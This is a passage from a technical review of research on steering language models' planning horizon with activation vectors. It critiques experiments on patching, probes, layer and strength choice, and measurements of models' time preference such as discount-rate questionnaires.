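Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked at how activations change over the few template tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. At the end-of-turn marker, activations were ordered by the deadline in the prompt, from seconds to centuries, but those leading to different choices still overlapped. They had separated by the time the template reached the word "assistant", so the researchers conclude that attention turns a graded time horizon into a preference between two options across these tokens.

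This account is plausible, but it rests on observing activations rather than patching them, and it doesn't easily explain why the two choices are separable even at layer 0, at the newline after "assistant". By then the model has applied only one round of attention to the raw tokens, so the separation can't depend on anything computed in later layers and must reflect something in the prompt itself. Option order is one candidate, because the same model's choices on similar investment prompts depended largely on it. If so, part of what looks like a preference forming could be the model encoding which option came first.

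Earlier in the prompt, the main axis of variation seemed to reverse between positions, with short deadlines at the negative end in some and at the positive end in others. A real reversal would be a problem for steering, because a fixed vector would push towards the long term at some tokens and towards the short term at others. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so if the researchers ran a separate analysis at each position, some of these reversals may be meaningless.

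### Moving only the horizon direction

Replacing a whole activation transfers everything that differs between two prompts, including wording and length. Gupta and Shenk therefore ran a narrower test that transfers only the position along the difference of means:

h_patched = h_short + (⟨h_long, d⟩ − ⟨h_short, d⟩) d

Here d is the difference of means scaled to length one, and ⟨h, d⟩ is how far h lies along d. If h_short = (1, 3), h_long = (5, 4) and d = (1, 0), full patching gives (5, 4) and the narrower version gives (5, 3). The narrower version is close to steering, except that a real pair of sentences determines the size of the push.

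In six of the seven models, the change altered the output. Gupta and Shenk measured the shift in the output probabilities as a KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes, and found values between about 0.001 and 0.1. They also compared this effect with that of full patching at each layer. In Pythia-12B and Gemma2-2B, the single direction reproduced less and less of the full effect in later layers. In Qwen3-8B the trend was reversed for explicit sentences, so there is no general rule about where one direction is enough.

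Llama-3.1-8B was the exception. Full patching worked normally, but moving the activation along the difference of means changed the output by only about 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸. Gupta and Shenk suggest that the model may use a direction quite unlike the difference of means, which would fit its unusual results on some of their other measures, or that they may have scaled the activations incorrectly. They say the run needs repeating.

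An effect this small seems more likely to come from a fault in the experiment than to be a real result. It is close to rounding error, and even a push in an irrelevant direction usually changes a model's output more. Panickssery and colleagues also used a difference of means to shift an older Llama model's answers about immediate and delayed rewards. If the result does hold up, though, a direction can separate short-term from long-term sentences almost perfectly and still be useless for steering.

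### The heads that encode the horizon and the heads that use it

Attention at each layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel and each add their output to the stream. Gupta and Shenk ranked the heads in each model by how accurately a probe could read the horizon from their output, then by how much patching each head changed the result, and compared the two rankings.

The ranking of heads by how well they encode the horizon had little in common with the ranking by causal effect. For explicit sentences, the rank correlation was between 0.04 and 0.31, where 1 would mean identical order. In nine of fourteen comparisons, the top ten heads in the two rankings did not overlap at all, and the largest overlap was three heads. The models have between 208 and 1,600 heads, so two unrelated rankings would also rarely share many of their top ten. The result therefore suggests that how well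 a head encodes the horizon is a poor predictor of its causal effect, but not that the model uses separate heads for encoding the horizon and acting on it.

Some of this gap may come from noisy measurement. Gupta and Shenk also measured causal importance by how much the output changed when they switched a head off. In Qwen3-14B, this measure had a correlation of only 0.23 with patching, hardly more than the 0.20 between patching and probe accuracy. The horizon was also easy to read from most heads, with median probe accuracies of 93 to 98 per cent, so small differences decided which heads ranked highest. Heads also played a minor part in most of the models. Patching had a noticeable effect for at most 27 per cent of heads in any model, compared with 72 to 100 per cent of MLPs in every model except Gemma2-2B.

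Steering adds its vector to the whole residual stream, so it doesn't depend on finding the right head. But the result does undermine the assumption that the model uses the horizon in the same place where a probe decodes it best.

The most direct test is to add the vector and see whether the answers change. Mráz and Shenk did this in Qwen3-32B and, as a control, also tried random vectors of the same length at right angles to the horizon vector. On held-out explicit questions, the horizon vector at layer 44 produced a gap of 59.4 percentage points in long-term choices between the best strengths in each direction. No random vector moved choices by more than 5.6 points from the unsteered model. Because the 59.4-point gap spans both directions, the comparable gap for a random vector is at most about 11 points, which is still much smaller. On implicit questions, the horizon vector's gap was 36.5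 points, and the largest random shift was 5.5.

This shows that the effect depends on the direction and isn't just the result of disturbing the model. However, a random vector is a weak control, and a vector for urgency would be a much stricter one.

### Curved or straight

Adding more of one vector moves the model's planning horizon steadily from days to centuries if horizons lie along a straight line in activation space. If they lie along a curve, adding a large multiple of the vector moves the activations outside their normal region.

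Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the geometry as curved and suggest that this is why output became incoherent at a steering strength of 60. However, adding a very large vector can damage output whatever the geometry. Gupta and Shenk describe the geometry as close to straight and recommend ordinary linear steering.

The measurements differ less than the descriptions of them do. Gupta and Shenk drew a smooth curve through the average activations for their ten horizons and divided its length by the straight-line distance between its ends, so a straight path would score 1. In the main text, they say that this ratio falls towards 1 in the middle layers, but their detailed figures put it at about 3 to 6 throughout the models, which means the path is far from straight.

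A winding path is compatible with their finding that position along one direction rises steadily with time. Similarly, someone climbing a spiral staircase gains height at a constant rate while walking much further than the height of the building. Some of the winding may also come from the wording of the time phrases. "In a decade" and "in a century" contain different words, and averaging over sentences doesn't remove this difference because it appears in every sentence.

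For steering, it matters more whether following the curve gives better results. Gupta and Shenk moved activations from the short end to the long end along both the curve and the straight line, let the remaining layers run, and scored how natural the resulting states were. In nine of fourteen combinations of model and sentence type, the difference between the routes never exceeded 0.0005. Three favoured the curve, and two favoured the straight line by tiny margins. The only large difference, which reached 0.248 in favour of the curve, was in Gemma2-2B with implicit sentences. That case was unusual because the final probe already gave "long" a probability of 0.93 before any steering.

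The score came from a final-layer probe that only distinguishes short from long. It doesn't measure whether the text becomes repetitive, vague or wrong, which is the kind of damage one would expect from leaving the curve. The study therefore gives no strong reason to prefer curved steering, but it also doesn't show that straight steering is harmless. Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave steering along the curve to future work, so neither study compares the two methods on generated text.

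### Time, urgency or tone

The most serious doubt is whether the direction represents time or the differences in urgency and abstraction that tend to come with it. Mráz and Shenk acknowledge that their vector may steer "a broader short-term/long-term answer register" and that high probe accuracy does not rule this out.

The implicit pairs are the most likely to mix time with urgency and concreteness, since the contrasts that Rios-Sialer and colleagues used include crisis versus foundation and tactical versus strategic. Transfer to explicit answers doesn't show that the direction represents time, because those answers can also differ in urgency and concreteness. When the researchers steered the model towards the short term, its advice included phrases such as "remain calm" and "prioritize urgency", which also suggests that the direction mixes time with urgency.

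Rios-Sialer and colleagues identify another confound in their test with everyday goals. About 46 per cent of the long-term goals involved a career or mastering a skill, so the model could have been detecting the language of achievement. They reply that attention at layer 24 also dominated in the investment prompts, which contain sums of money and dates but no such language. This is a good argument about attention at layer 24, but it doesn't establish what the steering vector represents.

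The inserted-phrase sentences from Gupta and Shenk are better at separating time from urgency, but some of the permitted phrases still convey urgency. "The platform team should patch the authentication service right now" sounds like an emergency, and "before tonight" sets a pressing deadline. Probe accuracy on these sentences therefore also can't show whether the probe detects time or urgency.

The graded test checks for urgency more directly. Events one year and fifty years away are both far from urgent, yet the position along the direction keeps rising between them. Urgency alone would not explain this rise, but abstraction might, since distant events are usually vaguer. Implausibility might also explain it, since some long waits are unrealistic, such as five hundred years for a child to be born.

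The strongest evidence that the vector partly represents time is its effect on choices between money now and more money later, a task with none of the crisis or strategy language of the training pairs. Mráz and Shenk treat this as only partial support, because urgency might also lead a model to advise taking the money now.

Researchers could test the confound directly by building a second vector u, of length one, from urgent and relaxed answers that share the same time horizon, and then removing it from the horizon vector:

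v′ = v − ⟨v, u⟩ u

In the earlier worked example, an urgent tone changed the horizon vector from (1, 0) to (0.6, −0.8). If the urgency direction is u = (0, 1), removing it gives v′ = (0.6, 0), which points in the original direction again. If v′ still changed choices about money at the same strength, urgency could not be the whole explanation. A much weaker effect would be harder to interpret, because a model may represent time and urgency partly along the same direction, so removing one would also remove some of the other. None of the three horizon papers reports such a test.

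## Choosing the layer and the strength

Steering with a vector requires choosing the layer and tokens at which to add it, and how strongly. These settings depend on one another. The norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth, so a strength that barely matters in a late layer can ruin the output in an early one.

The horizon studies steered at different tokens. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added their vector at every token, including those of the question, which altered the model's representation of the question. Mráz and Shenk steered only from the last token of the prompt onwards, so the model could still attend to unaltered representations of the question. Leaving the question unaltered might help the model stay factually accurate, but neither team compared the two choices.

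### The layer sweep in Qwen3-4B

Rios-Sialer and colleagues built their vector at layer 26, where their probe was most accurate, and added it at each layer from 19 to 27. They tested it on 20 held-out questions with explicit time words, supplying both answers and measuring how probable the model found each one:

S = average over questions of [mean log P(long-term answer) − mean log P(short-term answer)]

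Each mean is taken over the tokens of the answer, so that long answers aren't penalised. Without steering, S was 0.17, which means that a typical token of the long-term answer was about 1.2 times as probable as one of the short-term answer. Adding the vector raised the score at every layer:

| Strength α | Layer 19 | Layer 21 | Layer 22 | Layer 23 | Layer 25 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
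| 10 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 1.30 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.14 | 0.87 | not tested |

The best score was 1.39, at layer 22 with α = 50. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report the rise of 1.22 as about 3.4 times higher relative odds for the long-term answer (e^1.22 ≈ 3.4). These odds are per token, so if both answers were ten tokens long, the odds for the whole answers would change by a factor of 3.4^10, or roughly 200,000. Neither number measures how often the model would pick the long-term answer if it had to choose.

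At layer 22, the score rises almost linearly with steering strength, gaining about 0.25 for every 10 units and slowing only slightly by α = 50. But in pilot runs at α = 60, the model's own writing became incoherent. The score doesn't reflect this because the model only rates text supplied to it during the test.

This sweep used only positive strengths, so the evidence that the vector also works towards the short term comes from a second test.

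### Open-ended answers

For that test, the model wrote up to 90 tokens in reply to each of 13 neutral prompts, such as a request for advice on a major organisational challenge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the replies from −10 (clearly short-term) to +10 (clearly long-term). The table gives the average change in score from the unsteered reply, first for steering towards the long term and then towards the short term.

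| Layer | Strength 25 | Strength 40 | Strength 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | +1.1 / −1.7 | +1.2 / −4.7 | +2.3 / −5.7 |
| 20 | +1.8 / −1.9 | +2.0 / −3.6 | +2.4 / −3.4 |
| 21 | +1.8 / −2.0 | +2.2 / −3.5 | +2.7 / −2.9 |
| 22 | +1.2 / −1.2 | +2.4 / −2.8 | +2.2 / −4.0 |
| 23 | +1.2 / −0.8 | +1.6 / −1.0 | +1.7 / −2.4 |
| 26 | +1.2 / −0.5 | +1.0 / −1.0 | +1.0 / −0.1 |

Rios-Sialer and colleagues write that steering towards the long term produces "cleaner shifts", and suggest that the model may already sit slightly closer to the long-term end. If "cleaner" means larger, the claim doesn't hold in layers 19 to 22, where the shift towards the short term was larger in 11 of the 12 comparisons and equal in the other. "Cleaner" could mean steadier, since some of the short-term shifts shrink as the strength increases, but so does the long-term shift at layer 22. They may still be right about the model's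 starting point. A model that already leans towards the long term has less room to move further that way, which would make the short-term shifts larger, as in the table.

A more serious weakness of the scoring is that a model could score well by merely picking up vocabulary from the pairs used to make the vector, without giving later outcomes any more weight. Those pairs were written around contrasts such as fix versus build. The scoring instructions told Claude to look for explicit time-related words and how often they appeared, as well as for planning structure and themes, with "immediate triage versus systemic redesign" as an example. The researchers also did not check Claude's scores against human ratings.

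They report no random-direction control for either test, so it is hard to tell how large a shift a random push of the same size would cause. The results at layer 26 give a rough idea, since the long-term shift there was about 1 point at every strength and the short-term shift was nearly zero at the highest. With 13 prompts, changes of about a point may be mostly noise. The short-term shifts of 3 to 6 points at layers 19 to 22 are less likely to be noise.

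### Why earlier layers may look better

Layers 19 to 22 did better than layer 26 in both tests. Rios-Sialer and colleagues take this to mean that the model reads a time horizon most clearly in some layers and can be redirected most easily in others. At least part of the gap has simpler explanations.

A vector added earlier passes through more layers. Seven layers process a vector added at layer 19 before it reaches layer 26, and they change their own outputs in response. Steering earlier therefore includes much of the effect of steering later, plus the effects of these changes.

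Later layers can also counteract steering. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering one layer with a probe's weights changed the activations there, but the effect disappeared within a few layers and behaviour didn't change. Steering a range of layers carried the effect through to the output. Similarly, *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes that steering a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at layer 33 leaves more later computation to correct the disturbance than steering it at layer 50. The layers after the steered one can therefore strengthen the effect or undo it, and finding out which happens requires an experiment.

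The other explanation is that a fixed α is a smaller push relative to the stream in later layers. Gupta and Shenk found that activations in Qwen3-4B, a close relative of the steered model, grew in length from 7.5 after the first layer to 670 after the last. If the length grew by the same factor at every layer, the stream would be about 2.2 times as long at layer 25 as at layer 19, so α = 50 at layer 25 would be the same relative push as α = 23 at layer 19. The score at layer 25 was 0.87, while interpolating between the measured scores gives about 0.79 at layer 19, so the earlier layer's advantage would disappear under this assumption.

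This calculation shows that a sweep at fixed α can't separate the effect of the layer from the effect of relative strength. It doesn't show that the layers are equally good, because real growth is probably less even than the calculation assumes. The sweep also didn't find where scores start to fall at lower layers, because layer 19, the lowest tested, tied for the best score at α = 20.

### The layer sweep in Qwen3-32B

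Mráz and Shenk tested every fourth layer from 24 to 48 of the 64 layers in Qwen3-32B, at strengths from 2 to 128 in both directions. They computed a separate vector for each layer to avoid adding one layer's vector at another. For each layer, the table gives the gap in long-term choices between the best positive and best negative strengths, and the corresponding gap in average log-probability per token on the explicit questions.

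| Layer | Choice gap, explicit questions | Choice gap, implicit questions | Log-probability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 23.9 points | 4.6 points | 0.158 |
| 28 | 25.3 | 10.2 | 0.125 |
| 32 | 37.6 | 11.0 | 0.175 |
| 36 | 37.5 | 14.6 | 0.183 |
| 40 | 28.0 | 10.0 | 0.399 |
| 44 | 59.4 | 36.5 | 0.813 |
| 48 | 25.7 | 14.6 | 0.824 |

In Qwen3-32B, layer 44 was the best for changing choices on both sets of questions, by a wide margin. The difference of means had separated explicit answers most accurately at layer 24, so steering worked best above the best layer for reading answers, whereas in the 4-billion-parameter model it worked best below that layer. At most, the two studies share the finding that the best layers for steering and reading differ, and even this depends on the test. On choices about money, layer 32 had the largest effect in Qwen3-32B and layer 44 the smallest. Layer 32 was also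 where the difference of means read implicit answers best.

The peak at layer 44 is oddly narrow. Layer 48 shifted the log-probabilities just as much but changed fewer than half as many choices. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference, because repeated runs with random sampling gave a similar pattern. The choice rates leave out replies that the software couldn't parse, so part of the difference might come from which replies it could parse. Mráz and Shenk don't claim that any layer is uniquely best, and used layer 40 as a representative layer for their travel-planning test.

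The same α had more effect at layer 44 than at layer 24, even though the residual stream has a larger norm at layer 44, which made the push relatively smaller. Relative strength therefore can't explain the results of this sweep, though it could explain those in the smaller model.

### Can a probe tell us where to steer?

The best reading layer is uncertain. Rios-Sialer and colleagues held out 20 per cent of the 600 answers in their 300 pairs for testing, so the 99.2 per cent accuracy they found at layer 26 amounts to one mistake in 120. If a couple of answers had been classified differently, the peak could have moved by several layers. Gupta and Shenk, using other sentences and the closely related Qwen3-4B, found peaks about a third and two fifths of the way through the model, at roughly layers 12 and 14. Layers 19 to 22 are above these peaks, as layer 44 is above the best reading layer in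 the larger model.

Separation can still be a useful guide if it is measured differently. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, used the discriminability index d′:

d′ = distance between the two class averages / typical spread within a class

d′ is the distance between the classes divided by their spread, both measured along the steering direction. Two layers might each classify every answer correctly, but if d′ is 4 at one and 8 at the other, the classes are twice as far apart at the second, relative to their spread. Accuracy close to 100 per cent can't show this difference.

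The researchers swept layers 10 to 31 in three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, on five behaviours that included a preference for immediate rewards. For that behaviour, they compared the layer with the highest d′ with the best layer in the full sweep:

| Model | Myopic answers without steering | At the layer with the highest d′ | At the best layer in the sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 24% | 98% | 98% |
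| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68% | 86% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34% | 90% | 92% |

Across all five behaviours, the layer with the highest d′ recovered a median of 83 per cent of the possible improvement. Trying the top three layers recovered 97 per cent and took 15 steered runs instead of 110. In open-ended writing, the top three recovered a median of 90 to 100 per cent, depending on which tokens the vector came from.

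The match may be better partly because Hundia and colleagues did not scale their vectors to length one. The class averages usually move further apart as the stream grows, so the vectors they added also grew with depth. Their multiple-choice test also closely resembled the training examples, which probably helped.

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, reached the opposite conclusion with emotion vectors in three models that handle text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a probe read emotion best at layer 27, the last layer. Adding a joy vector there raised the measured probability of joy by 0.02, the same as a random vector did. Steering four earlier layers together raised it by 0.55. Their headline figure of 26 times compares this four-layer result with the result from layer 27 alone. Steering only layer 18 produced a rise of 0.15, about seven times the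 effect at layer 27, but its confidence interval just included zero. The failure at layer 27 isn't very surprising, since no layers remain after it to act on the vector.

Across the three models, the best steering layer was between 48 and 74 per cent of the way through the model, while the best reading layer ranged from 29 to 100 per cent. In one model, the best reading layer came before the best steering layer. Layer 22 of 36 and layer 44 of 64, at 61 and 69 per cent, both fall within the range for steering. This agreement is weak evidence because the horizon sweeps tested few layers outside that range. The smaller model's sweep ran from 53 to 75 per cent of its depth.

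Results on other behaviours give little reason to expect one layer to be best for every model. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) found that refusal was easiest to steer at layer 20 in a Qwen model, layer 10 in a Llama model and layer 8 in a Mistral model. For a new model, it is sensible to rank the layers by d′, try steering at several of the top ones, and measure the effect on the behaviour of interest.

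### Strength as a share of the stream

The length of the residual stream differs between models and layers, so α = 50 in one study can't be compared directly with α = 50 in another. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) deals with this by scaling the push to the activation it modifies:

h ← h + s‖h‖v

Here s is the relative strength, so s = 0.1 adds a vector one tenth as long as the current activation.

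Mráz and Shenk used a fixed α but reported how it compares with the size of the residual stream. In their test of short-term and long-term choices, the average length of an unsteered activation ranged from 202 at layer 24 to 355 at layer 48. Their largest strength, 128, is 63 per cent of the average length at layer 24 and 36 per cent at layer 48. A strength of 16 is under 8 per cent at every layer they steered.

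If the vector is at right angles to the stream, which is roughly true of most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, adding it at relative strength s turns the stream through an angle whose tangent is s. A strength of 8 per cent turns the stream by less than 5 degrees, and 63 per cent turns it by about 32 degrees. Layer normalisation then rescales the stream, which at 63 per cent leaves the stream's original contents about 15 per cent smaller than they would be without steering.

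Comparing α with the stream's total length can understate the strength of the steering, because the stream normally varies much less along one particular direction than its length suggests. A better measure is the distance between the average activations for long-term and short-term answers. For the vector that Rios-Sialer and colleagues built, these averages were 30.3 apart at layer 26, so steering there with α = 30.3 would move an average short-term activation to the long-term average. Their best setting, α = 50, is about 1.65 times that distance, and they used it at an earlier layer, where the averages were probably closer together.

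### Where the writing breaks down

Rios-Sialer and colleagues give no measurements of the incoherence at a strength of 60. Their best score came at 50, close to the point of failure, so an operator who picked the strength by maximising the score would have almost no safety margin.

Other kinds of steering show the same trade-off. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested vectors for personas and writing styles. The intended trait usually peaked at a moderate strength, while coherence and relevance fell steadily as strength increased. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steered prose between calm and stormy registers, using 224 combinations of layer and relative strength, with strengths from 5 to 50 per cent of the stream. Steering worked best in the middle layers at moderate to high strengths, but coherence got worse as strength increased.

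Strong steering disrupted Qwen3-32B less, at least when the model only had to choose between two answers. With random sampling, the parser failed to identify a choice in 6.6 per cent of unsteered replies to the explicit questions. Steering at layer 44 raised this to 12.2 per cent at α = 128 and lowered it to 2.4 per cent at α = −128, so the limit seems to differ between the two directions. Naming one of two options is also an easy test of coherence, and Mráz and Shenk suspect that the strongest positive steering began to damage the model's longer travel plans.

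Finding a safe strength therefore requires testing on the kind of text the model will write in use. Neither a 90-token reply nor a choice between two options closely resembles the output of an agent that works through hundreds of steps.

### A prediction from logarithmic encoding

If position along the horizon direction rises with the logarithm of time, as the evidence from graded time phrases roughly suggests, steering should multiply a model's horizon instead of adding a fixed number of years to it. Suppose that a horizon t has the position

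p = a·ln(t) + b

where a is how far the position moves for each unit of ln(t). Steering changes the position to p + α. The horizon t′ that would normally have this new position satisfies

a·ln(t′) + b = a·ln(t) + b + α

and therefore

t′ = t · e^(α/a)

With a = 2 and α = 4.6, the multiplier is e^2.3, or about 10, so one year becomes about ten years. Subtracting the same vector turns one year into about five weeks. Doubling α to 9.2 squares the multiplier, which turns one year into about a century.

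The formula also suggests a limit on useful strengths. The horizons in Gupta and Shenk's graded phrases span a factor of 182,500, whose natural logarithm is about 12.1, so they all fit within a distance of 12.1a. If a is 2, this distance is about 24 units, and α = 50 would push any of these horizons far outside the tested range. The formula should become inaccurate before that, because the measured positions appear to level off over several centuries.

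Nobody has tested this prediction on behaviour. The 3.4-fold change in Qwen3-4B doesn't support it, because that is a change in the odds between two fixed answers, not in the length of a horizon. When Gupta and Shenk increased the strength in ten steps, the probability of "long" from their final-layer probe followed an S-shaped curve almost perfectly. But a probe that only separates two classes produces such a curve whenever its input moves steadily in one direction, so the curve would look much the same whether steering multiplied the implied horizon or merely lengthened it.

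The prediction might fail for three reasons. The value of a must come from the same layer and direction as the steering vector, but Gupta and Shenk measured positions along a probe's direction, not along a difference of means. Dates of awaited events may also be spaced differently from planning horizons. And layers after the steered one may process an artificially shifted activation differently from one produced by a real horizon.

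Researchers could test this directly by asking the model for plans whose natural horizons range from a day to several decades, steering it with the same α each time, and having it state how far ahead each plan extends. If the prediction is right, every stated horizon should change by about the same factor.

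## Measuring the change in time preference

To say that steering made a model less patient, researchers need to know how patient it was before steering. They can easily give a language model the questions that psychologists use with people, but its apparent patience depends heavily on how they ask them.

### The Kirby questionnaire

Rios-Sialer and colleagues used a questionnaire that the psychologist Kirby and his co-workers developed to compare heroin users with other people. It has 27 questions, each offering a smaller sum today or a larger sum later. One of them offers 31 dollars today or 85 dollars in 7 days. Under the hyperbolic formula, V = A / (1 + kD), someone is indifferent between these when

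k = (85/31 − 1) / 7 ≈ 0.249

Someone who takes the 31 dollars therefore has a k above 0.249, and someone who waits has a k below it. Each question has its own cut-off, and the estimated k is the value consistent with the most answers.

| Who answered | k | Answers that agree with this k |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B as a heroin user | 0.0041 | 85% |
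| Qwen3-8B as a heroin user | 0.0025 | 89% |
| Human controls | 0.013 | 96% |
| Human heroin users | 0.025 | 94% |

All the models' k values are below 0.005. At k = 0.0025, 100 dollars in a year is worth about 52 dollars today, and at the human controls' k of 0.013 it is worth about 17 dollars. One Gemini model, one Claude model and Qwen3-8B got the same score, 0.0016, probably because the method can return only a limited set of values.

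The baseline prompt also assigned the Qwen models a role, that of a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. The heroin-user prompt raised k by a factor of about 1.6 in both models, close to the twofold difference between the human groups.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues then checked the result with a second method. They kept the immediate sum and the delay from each question and varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the dollar amount at which the model's answer flipped. If Qwen3-4B had a k of 0.0025, the flips should have implied values close to that. They found a flip on 26 of the 27 questions, but the median implied k was 0.018, seven times the questionnaire's figure and higher than that of the human controls.

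They conclude that the models lack a stable preference. The search method may add to the confusion, because repeatedly halving the range assumes that each question has a single switching point. If a model's answers flip back and forth as the sum rises, the search will settle on one of the flips more or less by accident, although such a model has no well-defined k to find anyway.

### Reasoning step by step

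Asking the models to reason briefly before answering had opposite effects in the two sizes. In Qwen3-4B, the number of questions with a switching point fell from 26 to 10, because the model chose the immediate money almost regardless of the later amount. It chose 31 dollars now over 620 dollars in a week, reasoning that immediate access could be useful. When the later sum was 85 dollars, it also cited inflation, although inflation matters little over seven days.

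Reasoning raised the number of switching points in Qwen3-8B from 8 to 12. Real heroin users are less patient than other people, but when the model played a heroin user, it chose the later sum on 22 of the 27 original questions. Its reasoning was that waiting might help the user's recovery.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues count a missing switching point as extreme impatience. That fits the smaller model, but a model that always chooses to wait, regardless of the sum, also has no switching point. Qwen3-8B once chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had immediately. The number of switching points is therefore a poor measure of patience, and the two models' answers show their opposite reactions more clearly than the counts do.

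Qwen3-4B's reasoning didn't always determine its answer. In one case, it wrote that it would prefer 14 dollars today and then answered "LATER". On another question, it gave nearly the same argument for immediate money at 924 and 925 dollars, but answered "NOW" at 924 and "LATER" at 925.

### Other measurements

The investment prompts described earlier, which offered 20,000 dollars in six months or a larger sum in ten years, provide another check on k when they set no deadline. At k = 0.0025, 20,000 dollars in six months is worth about 13,700 today and 100,000 dollars in ten years about 9,900, so Qwen3-4B should have taken the smaller sum. It chose the 100,000 dollars 96.9 per cent of the time. People discount large sums less steeply than small ones, so the size of the sums may explain part of this discrepancy, but the k from the questionnaire clearly doesn't predict the model's choices on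 a different set of prompts.

Some larger models' answers to these prompts were no easier to interpret. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year option every time that option was listed second, but only 23 per cent of the time when it was listed first. GPT-5.4 behaved more like an investor, choosing the ten-year option 62.5 per cent of the time when it paid 100,000 dollars and every time when it paid 300,000.

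Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave twelve models a task with much smaller stakes. Each of eight questions offered a choice between a reward in one week and 20 cents in four weeks, with the earlier reward falling from 20 cents in the first question to 13 in the last. The model had to name the first question at which it would choose to wait. The researchers converted this answer into a discount factor and compared the averages under instructions to be future-oriented and present-oriented.

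The largest possible difference was 0.33, and only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, came near it. GPT-4o sometimes became less patient when told to think of the future, and Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial. The format may have favoured reasoning models, since the others had to work through eight choices at once and reply with only a number.

The task also has a low ceiling. A model that switches at the second question, preferring 20 cents in four weeks to 19 cents in one week, gets the task's highest discount factor, 0.95. Any k below about 0.0025 produces this answer, so the task couldn't distinguish between most of the values in the questionnaire results above.

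In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) varied both the delay and the premium for waiting, and fitted a curve to the models' choices. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-4B needed a smaller premium for a longer delay, so no discount rate makes sense for it. Qwen3-8B showed the usual pattern, though it discounted short delays only weakly.

### A job search instead of a choice of sums

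*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, measured models' patience without asking them about it. Each model played an unemployed worker who receives a daily benefit and one job offer a day. Accepting an offer fixes the wage permanently, and refusing it means waiting for another. A patient worker holds out for a higher wage.

In the simplest case, the benefit is 100 dollars a day, today's offer is 150, and the worker knows that tomorrow's will be 200. With a daily discount factor β, accepting is worth 150 / (1 − β), and waiting is worth 100 + β · 200 / (1 − β). The two are equal at β = 0.5, so a worker who accepts has a β below 0.5. In the experiment, future offers were random and the worker had a small chance of dying each day, but the researchers inferred β from the lowest wage the worker would accept in much the same way.

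The models' average β was mostly between 0.2 and 0.8. Even at 0.8, 100 dollars in ten days would be worth about 11 dollars today, whereas at Qwen3-4B's questionnaire value of 0.0025 it would be worth about 98. The two studies used different models, but their patience is unlikely to differ this much.

A more likely explanation is that the job search also tests whether a model can calculate the value of waiting. A model that underestimates the chance of a better offer looks impatient even if it doesn't discount the future at all. Many models sometimes accepted wages below the benefit they already had, which no degree of impatience would justify. Wording also affected the results: compared with a version about selling a financial asset, the job version raised the estimated β by 0.46 in Mistral Small 3.1 and lowered it by 0.38 in Phi 4.

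Human discount rates have similar problems. *Why wait?* (2026) notes that they are hard to estimate precisely and only weakly predict what people do outside the laboratory. A steering experiment can avoid part of this difficulty because the same model answers the same questions with and without the vector, and the experiment needs only the difference.

### Choosing between two written answers

Mráz and Shenk first tested Qwen3-32B on 100 explicit questions held out of the vector's training set. Each prompt gave a question with a short-term and a long-term answer, in random order, and the model chose one. The table gives the share of long-term choices when they steered at layer 44, the most effective layer for this test. In the first column of results, the model always wrote its most probable next token. The second column gives the average of five runs in which the model picked tokens at random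 according to their probabilities.

| Strength α | Most probable token | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| −128 | 33.7% | 40.6% |
| 0 | 76.8% | 74.3% |
| +128 | 93.1% | 91.4% |

The two steering effects are closer in size when measured in odds than in points. Steering towards the short term divided the odds of a long-term choice by 6.5, and steering towards the long term multiplied them by 4.1. The difference in points is larger, at 43 against 16, partly because the unsteered model was already close to the top of the scale and had less room to rise.

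Random vectors of the same length changed the rate on these questions by at most 5.6 points. The smaller of the horizon vector's two effects was about three times that size.

The sampled rates have error margins of about 2 points, but these cover only the variation between repeated answers to the same questions. A different set of 100 questions could easily shift a single rate by 4 or 5 points, which is too little to overturn the main result.

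The meaning of the result is less certain because the test answers contained the same kind of time words as the training answers, so a vector that merely favoured those words would pass the test.

### Offers of money

The second test looks quite different from the training pairs. The prompt comes from a user who can take one sum now or another after a delay, asks "What should I choose?", and wants an answer of a few words. Mráz and Shenk varied three things:

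- the ratio of the later sum to the immediate one: 1, 1.01, 1.1, 1.5, 2, 5, 10 or 100
- the delay, in twelve steps from one hour to 3,650 days
- the scale, in eight steps, so that the immediate sum ranged from 30 to 800 dollars

There are 8 × 12 × 8 = 768 prompts for each combination of layer and strength. The prompts give delays in days where possible ("in 365 days" rather than "in a year"), so that the model doesn't react to the associations of a word like "year". Varying the scale keeps the result from depending on particular dollar amounts.

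The researchers summarised the answers for each delay as an indifference multiplier, which estimates how many times larger the later sum must be before the model recommends waiting. The answers do not switch cleanly from "now" to "later" at one ratio, so they averaged over all eight ratios instead of reading the multiplier off the switching point.

They first took the natural logarithm of each ratio, which puts the ratios on a line from ln 1 = 0 to ln 100 ≈ 4.61. Each ratio then gets the stretch of the line that is closer to it than to its neighbours. The method multiplies the width of each stretch by the share of "now" answers at that ratio, adds up the products and converts the total back from a logarithm:

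m* = exp(Σ w_i q_i)

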